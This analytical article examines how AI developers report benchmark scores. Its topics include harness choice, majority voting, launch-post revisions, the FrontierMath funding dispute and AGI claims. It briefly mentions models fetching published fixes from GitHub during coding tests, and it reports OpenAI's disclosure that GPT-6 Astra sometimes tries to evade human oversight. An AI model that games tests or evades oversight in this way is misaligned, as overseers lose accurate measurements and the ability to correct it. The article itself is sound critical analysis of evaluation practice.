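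Many such comparisons use one run per harness, but rerunning the same test rarely gives the same score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently the best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. In the largest exceptions, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

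*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found small effects. Across 642 tasks, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in results and the harness 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had written that their thesis would be refuted by a controlled experiment in which results varied more between models than between harnesses. This result comes close to refuting it, although it covers only three models.

The findings are compatible if switching between well-made general harnesses barely changes a model's score, while using one that lacks something the model needs can lower it by dozens of points. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The choice of harness is therefore most likely to mislead when a developer tests its own model in a harness that suits it and takes its rivals' scores from one that doesn't suit them.

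A setting that few readers would think to ask about can invalidate a test. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had internet access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

### Repeated attempts and graders

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If the tester asks five times and takes the majority answer, the model succeeds when at least three of the five attempts are right:

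10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The score rises from 60% to 68%, although the model has not changed. A more generous method, called pass@5, counts a question as solved if any of five attempts is right.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 65 | At least one of 5 (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 5% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
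| 80% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Voting on a yes-or-no question helps only if the model is right more often than not. When many answers are possible, the right one only has to be the most common, so voting can help a model that is right 30% of the time if its wrong answers vary. Voting doesn't help on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the benefit depends on how consistent the model is. A customer could use voting too, but would pay for every attempt. Pass@5 is useful to a customer only if the customer has some way to recognize the right answer among the five.

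Averaging over several attempts, by contrast, makes a score more precise without raising it on average. In its methodology for an earlier version of its Muse Spark model, Meta reported pass@5 on one image benchmark, whose leaderboard uses that measure, and averages over 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified. It also corrected faulty tests for three of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, which could have changed the score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

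Another AI model often grades open-ended answers, and the developer may choose one of its own. For HealthBench Professional, a medical test in the GPT-6 Astra launch post, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 grade the answers, including those from Anthropic's models. If a grader favours the style of its own developer's models, those models' scores can rise without anyone reporting a false number.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

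OpenAI welcomed the public to the "AGI era" when it launched Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The three scores at the top of its launch post included 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human.

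The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve results:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
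| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less. In this test, the harness affected the score far more than the effort setting did.

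OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains the difference. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on one setting that carries the reasoning forward from each action to the next and another, called compaction, that summarizes a long record instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

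The 99.9% is also the best of six adapter results, which average 98.3%. OpenAI disclosed that its published scores were "the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the 1.3-point difference between high and max effort may be due to chance. Picking the best effort level added little here, while the choice of harness added 36 points at maximum effort.

#### The comparison with older models

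OpenAI's table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. The scores for Sol and Opus came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra was tested on the company's own harness with two settings changed. In a copy of the post from 5 September, the footnote does not mention that the other two models were tested on a different harness.

OpenAI's Ted Sanders, a co-author of the July article, conceded on the forum Hacker News on launch day that the comparison with Sol was not like for like. He said that OpenAI had no matching figure for Sol but expected it to be roughly 30%. It is plausible that OpenAI lacked the figure, because the published scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private, and OpenAI had tested Sol with the new settings on the public games. But ARC Prize published Astra's score in the standard harness the same day, and OpenAI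 could fairly have compared that score with Sol's 7.8%.

The improvement over Sol is 55 points if both models use the standard harness and about 70 if both use the adapter, by Sanders's estimate. The mixed comparison put it at 92. Astra was a large advance on any of these measures, but many readers saw only the largest figure. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage had repeated the scores of 99.9% and 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

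#### Whether the adapter reflects real use

OpenAI argues that the adapter is the fairer test because the company trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Any paying developer can turn on the same settings, and Sanders said OpenAI had not tuned them for the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely agreed in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to all users. He accepted that settings might then differ between providers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

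ARC Prize kept the standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface and lets each one choose which notes to keep. It had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That objection does not apply to OpenAI's adapter, which contains no strategies for particular games. ARC Prize now publishes both the adapter score, which is more useful to someone using Astra in Codex, and the standard score, which is better for comparing companies' models.

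Rivals' scores also depend on the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, an article promoting the company's own harness, reports that score for Opus 5 across 25 games. The harness let the model write and run its own programs, so the result is not equivalent to Astra's, but it shows that Opus 5 could score far higher than 30.2%. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. Astra's 70-point lead over Opus 5 in the launch post is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead of its rivals OpenAI was.

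### How the Astra launch post changed

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. The last column below gives the figures from the 5 September copy of the post.

| Result | First copy | Later copies | Copy of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
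| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
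| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Two of the temporary changes clearly favoured Astra. One halved its hallucination rate, or how often it makes false statements on an internal test. The other lowered Fable 5.1's mathematics score by nearly ten points, which doubled Astra's lead from 9.8 to 19.6 points. Both were gone by 5 September. The increases for the two Anthropic models on the medical test remained, as did Astra's gain of 0.2 points in coding.

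Astra's reported ARC-AGI-3 score had changed even before publication. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure matches ARC Prize's result at high effort. OpenAI may simply have decided to report the highest score at any setting instead of the score at maximum effort.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Separate teams calculate the results and send them to a central team. This explanation fits most of the changes, but Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell by about ten points, from 87.8% to 78%. That test is small, though. The published scores are consistent, to within rounding, with a test of 41 problems, which would make the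 drop only four problems. A rerun or a different source for the score could account for that.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They said that a company can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that this helps its marketing. They also criticized the system card for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2% figure came from a better measurement, a lucky run or a mistake.

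Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes. He said the model version, settings, harness and grading are usually still changing in the days before a launch, though companies should explain what they revised. Routine revision is the more likely explanation for the Astra changes as a whole, since a company trying only to flatter its model would not have raised rivals' scores or restored the worse hallucination rate. But the flattering figures were online on launch day, when the post drew the most attention, and the archived copies cannot show who approved them or why. OpenAI also weakened its case by giving Forlini three explanations for withdrawing the post: a software bug, an internet outage and finally a reason it could not disclose but said was unrelated to the scores.

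ExploitBench measures how well models attack recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0%, seven times the 5.5% listed for Sol but only 3.4 times the 11.5% that OpenAI had briefly published for Sol. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher Sol figure came from a reasoning level not sold to customers. Yet in a footnote to the post, it called the 5.5% an artifact of a 300-turn limit that customers using Sol at maximum effort would not face. OpenAI had justified Astra's settings on ARC-AGI-3 by their resemblance to real use, but the ExploitBench score it published for Sol did not, by its own account, reflect real use. Both choices made Astra's improvement look larger. OpenAI disclosed them in footnotes, so deception is a poor description, but a reader who looked only at the tables would have overestimated the progress from Sol to Astra.

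### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI reported that its new model Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition. The text of xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes this as a "cons@64" result, meaning that the model attempted each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared it with a score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high that allowed only one attempt per problem. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, set out the numbers:

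| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the comparison |

When each model had one attempt, OpenAI's model beat both of xAI's. Voting also reversed the ranking of xAI's two models, because Grok 3 gained 16 points from it and the smaller model gained 9.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that xAI had only copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix found this unconvincing. OpenAI had also mixed the two methods in a chart, but it had given the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that its new model could win with a single attempt. xAI's comparison instead favored the product xAI was promoting.

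xAI had the single-attempt scores and published them too, so it knew how much of the lead came from voting. The chart is good evidence that xAI chose a flattering comparison, but not that it tried to hide the method. Nor is there much sign that it did so for investors. xAI had closed a $6 billion round eight weeks earlier, and it was trying to win subscribers from OpenAI. Its later conduct also varied. For Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it published a table of ten benchmarks in which rivals had the best score on seven, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post whose author had expected to find cherry-picking.

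### Coding-agent scores in September 2026

In early September 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched models within days of each other and published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, pointed out that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment, though they look like a ranking. Meta, for example, ran the test itself with its model at maximum effort, and the developer site Tenten noted that the result was not on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

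The companies also assembled their comparison tables from several sources. Google and Meta disclosed that they had taken many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from the rivals themselves. OpenAI's three Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam are identical to those Anthropic had published. Marie does not object to reusing scores if the conditions match. But a company can tune the settings for its new model and run it at the highest effort, while a rival's score may be older or come from a lower setting.

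Scores for the same model can then differ widely. On AutomationBench, a test of office work, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies found that Claude Opus 5 did better, but Meta's scores were about twice as high. A reader who took one model's score from Anthropic's table and the other's from Meta's could make either model appear far ahead.

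The top three DeepSWE scores are within 1.7 points of each other. According to Liu and Han, repeated runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, so a lead that small does not establish that Meta had the best coding model. Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents gave a different order, with Fable 5.1 leading at 70 points and Astra at 67, as TNW reported. That index combines other tests, so it does not prove any of the DeepSWE scores wrong.

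OpenAI's table left out Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had a higher DeepSWE score than Astra, so Astra had the highest score in the table. OpenAI may have left the model out for that reason, or it may not have had time to add a model launched that week, although it did include Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Anthropic, which was preparing its IPO, published the lowest of the four scores, below the 73.7% listed in OpenAI's table for the older Claude Opus 5. Meta, which could pay for its models out of advertising profits, published the highest. If the need for investors' money had driven these scores, Anthropic should have had the strongest reason to find better conditions for its model. However, four scores are too few to rule out an effect of fundraising, and nobody outside the companies knows how many settings each one tried.

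## Paying for, owning or designing the test

The four companies that published DeepSWE scores in September 2026 chose their own test conditions, but another company, Datacurve, wrote the test. Developers often have closer ties to the tests they report. They may pay for a test, hold its questions and answers, or share owners or staff with its makers.

### What each tie could do to a score

A developer that commissions a test can steer it towards skills its next model is good at, or insist that the maker keep the payment secret. Payment alone does not give the model the answers, but a maker that hopes for another commission may favour the client's models without being told to. A researcher could look for evidence of such influence in the contract, or check whether the developer's models rank higher on this test than on similar tests it did not pay for.

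Access to the questions and answers is a more direct threat. Suppose a model can solve 10% of a test's problems without having seen them, but its developer has trained it on one sixth of the problems and it has memorized those answers. It will score 1/6 + 5/6 × 10%, or 25%. Even a developer that never trains on the problems can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. The usual check is a holdout set, a group of questions the developer has never had. The model that memorized answers would score 25% on the questions its developer has and 10% on the holdout set.

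Shared owners or staff make it easier for a test's maker to pass questions to a developer, and they give the developer some influence over the design. Design matters a great deal in hard tests because their makers often discard any question that current models can answer. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of questions, and whether A solves a question is unrelated to whether B does. If the makers discard every question that A can answer, A will score 0% on the rest and B will still score 50%. A researcher would therefore want to know which models the makers used to filter the questions.

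### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not mention OpenAI in the release. On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a sentence to its paper the same day thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

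That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. According to the post, most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

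Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked before the November release but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

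Epoch's statements did not fully agree. Besiroglu said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, but the later account says Epoch was always free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Both can be true, since Epoch could have mentioned a sponsor without naming it. Besiroglu also spoke of the holdout set as if it existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the group was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

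The planned holdout was also weaker than its name suggests. OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without the solutions, so its staff could in principle have worked out the answers. The holdout was also small, so if a model scores 25% on the other 250 problems, chance alone can move its holdout score about 13 points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50)). The holdout could expose memorization on the scale of the example above, but not an unfair gain of five points.

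#### What the case established

OpenAI paid for the test, had most of the answers and kept its role secret until the day it announced a record. Readers in December therefore did not know they were comparing o3 with rival models whose developers had never seen the problems. The omission was serious even if the score was accurate.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The company had not answered Meyer's question about this when his article appeared. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and that it deliberately made OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. The secrecy supports the complaint that the presentation was misleading, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead. OpenAI may have wanted a hard mathematics test for its own research and kept the contract confidential out of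 habit.

#### The released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch's own test gave it about 10%, 15 points below the result OpenAI had announced in December. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch 290, as Epoch believed, that gap is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI had said in December that it used a great deal of computation to get its result. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the released model was a different, smaller one.

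The lower score is poor evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. If it had, the released o3 would probably have reproduced many of the answers too. The more likely fault is that the tested and released versions differed, as with Llama 4 that same month. OpenAI's conduct was milder than Meta's, because it had presented o3 in December as a model not yet on sale.

OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch withheld the solutions to 20 of its 48 problems. In January 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. If the model had memorized solutions, it would have done better on the 28. This clears GPT-5.2 Pro, not o3, but it shows that withholding solutions can also protect a developer from suspicion.

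#### The funding round

OpenAI was between funding rounds when it announced o3, and a record in mathematics was useful to a company that needed to raise money. OpenAI had closed a $6.6 billion round in October 2024, and the press first reported talks about the next round, which reached $40 billion, at the end of January 2025. A week after announcing o3, OpenAI said in a post about its corporate structure that it needed to raise more money than it had imagined.

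No public document links the Epoch contract or the announcement date to the round. OpenAI had commissioned the problems before November, so it cannot have known what o3 would score on them or when it would next raise money. OpenAI was also letting employees sell up to $1.5 billion of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, and they had until 24 December to decide. It had set the terms in November, so news of o3 could not raise the price and was more likely to persuade staff to keep their shares.

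### Who writes benchmarks

FrontierMath was unusual for its secrecy, not for its link to industry. Baack and colleagues looked up the employers of the people who wrote the benchmarks in the launch posts of 2025:

| Developers that published scores | Benchmarks counted | Authors in industry | Authors in academia | Authors in nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | all | 43.9% | 39.0% | 10.1% |
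| All 11 | new in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% | 6.8% |
| Western | all | 52.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% |
| Western | new in 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% | 7.4% |
| Chinese | all | 42.6% | 42.8% | 14.7% |
| Chinese | new in 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% | 8.3% |

Industry's share is higher among new benchmarks for both groups, and much higher for Western developers. This may be partly because a developer can publish scores on its own test the day it finishes it, while a university's test may need a year to become known. The percentages are also shares of authors rather than tests. The 198 authors with more than one affiliation made up 8.1% of the total, which implies about 2,400 authors, so one test with hundreds of contributors could shift the figures by several points.

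"Industry" also includes companies that sell data or testing, and the table does not show how often AI developers published scores on tests written by their own staff. They sometimes do. OpenAI, for example, created GDPval and the HealthBench medical tests, and prepared SWE-bench Verified.

A developer's own test does not always favor its models. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's Muse Spark scored 42.8% on OpenAI's HealthBench Hard and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 40.1%, though Meta ran that comparison. The greater advantage of owning a test may be the freedom to stop publishing its results, as OpenAI did with GDPval when it launched Astra.

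### Humanity's Last Exam and Meta

In July 2026 critics complained about the ties between Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang. The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety designed and paid for the test. The paper describing it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), lists Wang as one of three senior supervisors. In June 2025 Meta paid about $15 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, and Wang, then Scale's chief executive, moved to Meta, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). He was Meta's chief AI officer by the time Weiss published *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026).

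*Nature* received the paper in May 2025, a month before the deal, and accepted it in November, five months after. The published version lists Wang only under Scale AI, and its authors declare no competing interests. That declaration is hard to defend, because even before Meta invested, Scale sold labeled data to the developers whose models the exam ranks, including Google and OpenAI.

A deliberate bias toward Meta is unlikely, despite the undeclared interest, because the makers had chosen the original questions before Wang joined Meta. They offered $500,000 in prizes and took submissions from nearly 1,000 experts. Of about 70,000 attempted questions, they kept the 13,000 that leading models could not answer, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. The makers published all 2,500, so every developer has had the same chance to train on them. They also kept two private sets to detect models that had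 done so. Meta would gain an unfair advantage only if someone at Scale or the Center passed it the private questions, which would make that check useless. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

Independent scores do not suggest that Meta had an advantage either. Artificial Analysis gave the first Muse Spark 39.9% on the exam, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (44.7%) and GPT-5.4 (41.6%). Its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 45%, between Claude Opus 4.8 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (44%) (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The newer model did worse on professional tasks, where it still trailed the leaders, but many models are better at answering questions than at office work.

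The choice of settings made a larger visible difference. Meta reported 58% for the first Muse Spark in a "contemplating" mode, 18 points above the independent score for the model's ordinary "thinking" mode. Meta could have published that figure no matter who wrote the exam.

### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, has admitted that its work with an AI developer spoiled one of its tests. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It exercised that right soon after its June stock market listing. The purchase had not closed when SpaceX's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). The two companies had trained the model together, partly on Cursor's records of how programmers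 work.

Cursor also runs a benchmark called CursorBench. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* left out Grok 4.5's score on it, explaining in a footnote that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in the training data and given the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor said it had removed the code from the data for later models and was working on a larger update to the test. However, the caption of the results chart on a product page, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, still lists CursorBench. The caption may be left over from an earlier draft.

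Only Cursor could easily have discovered this leak, because an outsider would have needed both the training data and the code. The admission counts in Cursor's favor. So do its earlier CursorBench results, which put its own model, Composer 2.5, at 63.2%, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3% at their highest settings. A flattering Grok score also would not have earned Cursor's owners a higher price from SpaceX, because the two companies had fixed the price in April.

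SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) did not use CursorBench either. Its first chart showed results on Datacurve's DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis ran with each model in its own developer's harness. Grok 4.5 came third with 62.0%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 55.75%. The post also gave results from a newer version of DeepSWE, which Datacurve ran with all models in the same harness. Grok scored 53% on that version and Opus 59%. Outsiders wrote and ran both versions, but SpaceXAI chose which to put first, and it led with the one in which Grok beat Opus. That order suited Elon Musk's description of Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model", quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

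The launch was SpaceX's first AI release since its listing. The company had already collected $75 billion from selling shares in the listing, so the chart could help its share price but not increase that amount.

### How evaluators earn their money

Testing leading models is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark cost about $359,000 in total. Writing a test can also be expensive. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. Developers are obvious customers for this work because they have money and need the results, but their own models are the ones being tested.

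Arena, the voting site where Meta promoted Llama 4, has moved furthest from its academic origins. It raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, and $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion. In September 2025 it began selling private evaluations to developers and other businesses, and by December these were bringing in about $30 million a year. The January valuation was about 57 times that annual revenue. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow quickly, and much of that growth has to come from companies whose models Arena ranks.

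The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Arena's first funding round, has also invested in two of those companies, xAI and Mistral.

An evaluator in this position has some of the same incentives as a developer. Suppose ten developers each pay it $3 million a year. If a harsh report drives one away, the evaluator immediately loses a tenth of its sales. A lenient report harms it later, and only if someone notices. Companies that rate bonds have long faced this problem, because the borrowers they rate also pay them. An evaluator that raises venture capital also wants to show investors more customers and more attention before they set its share price. A record score on its leaderboard helps attract that attention, so the evaluator and the developer can both gain from the same announcement.

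Companies that rank AI models also have a financial incentive to be fair, since developers have little reason to pay for a ranking that nobody trusts. Artificial Analysis, which also sells services to companies, says that nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings. To check whether payment affects a ranking, a researcher could compare each developer's position in it with its position on tests run by others, both before and after the developer became a client. This would require a list of clients and the dates they signed up.

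Nonprofit evaluators depend less on sales. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of their models. ARC Prize is also a nonprofit with donors. But donors may have investments or strong views, and an evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs them to let it test models before launch. A developer that dislikes a report can give its next model to another evaluator instead.

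Epoch AI combines grants with commissioned work, so OpenAI has been both its client and the subject of its tests. Epoch still published the 10% score for o3, which embarrassed OpenAI. The FrontierMath contract left Epoch free to publish such results but restricted it from revealing who had paid.

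## Claims of general intelligence and of danger

Investors also pay for models that a developer has yet to build, which no evaluator can score, however it earns its money. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue ($1.5 trillion against $68 billion). Most of that price depended on what Claude might do in later years.

Suppose investors see a 95% chance that a developer will be worth $500 billion and a 5% chance that it will build something that makes it worth $20 trillion. Its expected value is $1.475 trillion. If a speech persuades them that the second chance is 6%, the expected value rises 13%, to $1.67 trillion. No benchmark can show whether the true chance is 5% or 6%, so investors have to rely on arguments, many of which come from the developer.

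### The 2023 pitch deck

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

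This gave investors a reason to hurry, since a stake in a company that missed the deadline might be worth little. They also could not test the prediction for at least two years.

By late 2026 no developer had such a lead. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September to retake first place from Anthropic, and by mid-November Google and Anthropic had models within about two points of Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Meta, which had done badly with Llama 4 in 2025, was level with the leaders on one programming benchmark. The prediction was about the models that come after 2026, so it could still come true, but a decisive lead ought to be visible by now.

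The deck greatly underestimated the cost. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its IPO, 28 times the sum in the deck. Investors who bought shares in 2023 have still made a great deal of money, so they have little reason to be more skeptical of the next forecast.

Anthropic still argues along similar lines. Mowshowitz reads its 2026 prospectus as setting out a core business plan of having AI models build their own successors, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. That summary gives no date, and a forecast without a date is even harder to prove wrong.

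### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 2 September 2026, the day before the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The phrase could mean that Astra is AGI or only that it belongs to a period in which AGI will arrive, so OpenAI can defend the weaker claim even if listeners take away the stronger one.

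OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

The launch results do not establish this. OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, which scored only 41.4% on the office tasks in AutomationBench. Even a perfect GDPval score would not have been enough, because the test supplies defined tasks, whereas employees also have to work out what needs doing. Much valuable work, such as nursing and building, is physical, and a model without a body cannot do it.

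It is also hard to claim that Astra meets the condition about autonomy, because an employer cannot yet leave a system to work alone if it needs close monitoring. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that Astra still sometimes tries to evade human oversight, and The Next Web reported that the company had accepted a 20% increase in computing costs to monitor its models.

To test the charter's definition fairly, researchers would draw a random sample of jobs, weighted by the wages they pay, and give a model and an experienced employee the same month of work. Judges would compare the results without knowing which was which, and the researchers would count how often somebody had to step in. OpenAI has published no such test of Astra.

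Brockman's best evidence for the claim came from ARC Prize's benchmark, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Within the test, Astra was very efficient. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra needed on average about half as many actions per level as the median player who finished that level.

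However, the games cover only a small part of "any skill." Their rules and goals are fixed, unlike those of most real situations. ARC Prize had warned when it released the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in its standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% instead of 99.9%. ARC Prize acknowledged that Astra was a major advance, but on the published evidence, Astra did not meet either organization's definition.

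#### The link to a stock market listing

Journalists quickly connected Brockman's phrase to money. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times's account of the launch included OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and planned listing. The Next Web called the phrase a declaration by an interested party "at a moment when the declaration is worth money." A week after the launch, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms that it expected to write OpenAI's offering documents. Within another week, the press reported talks with investors at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

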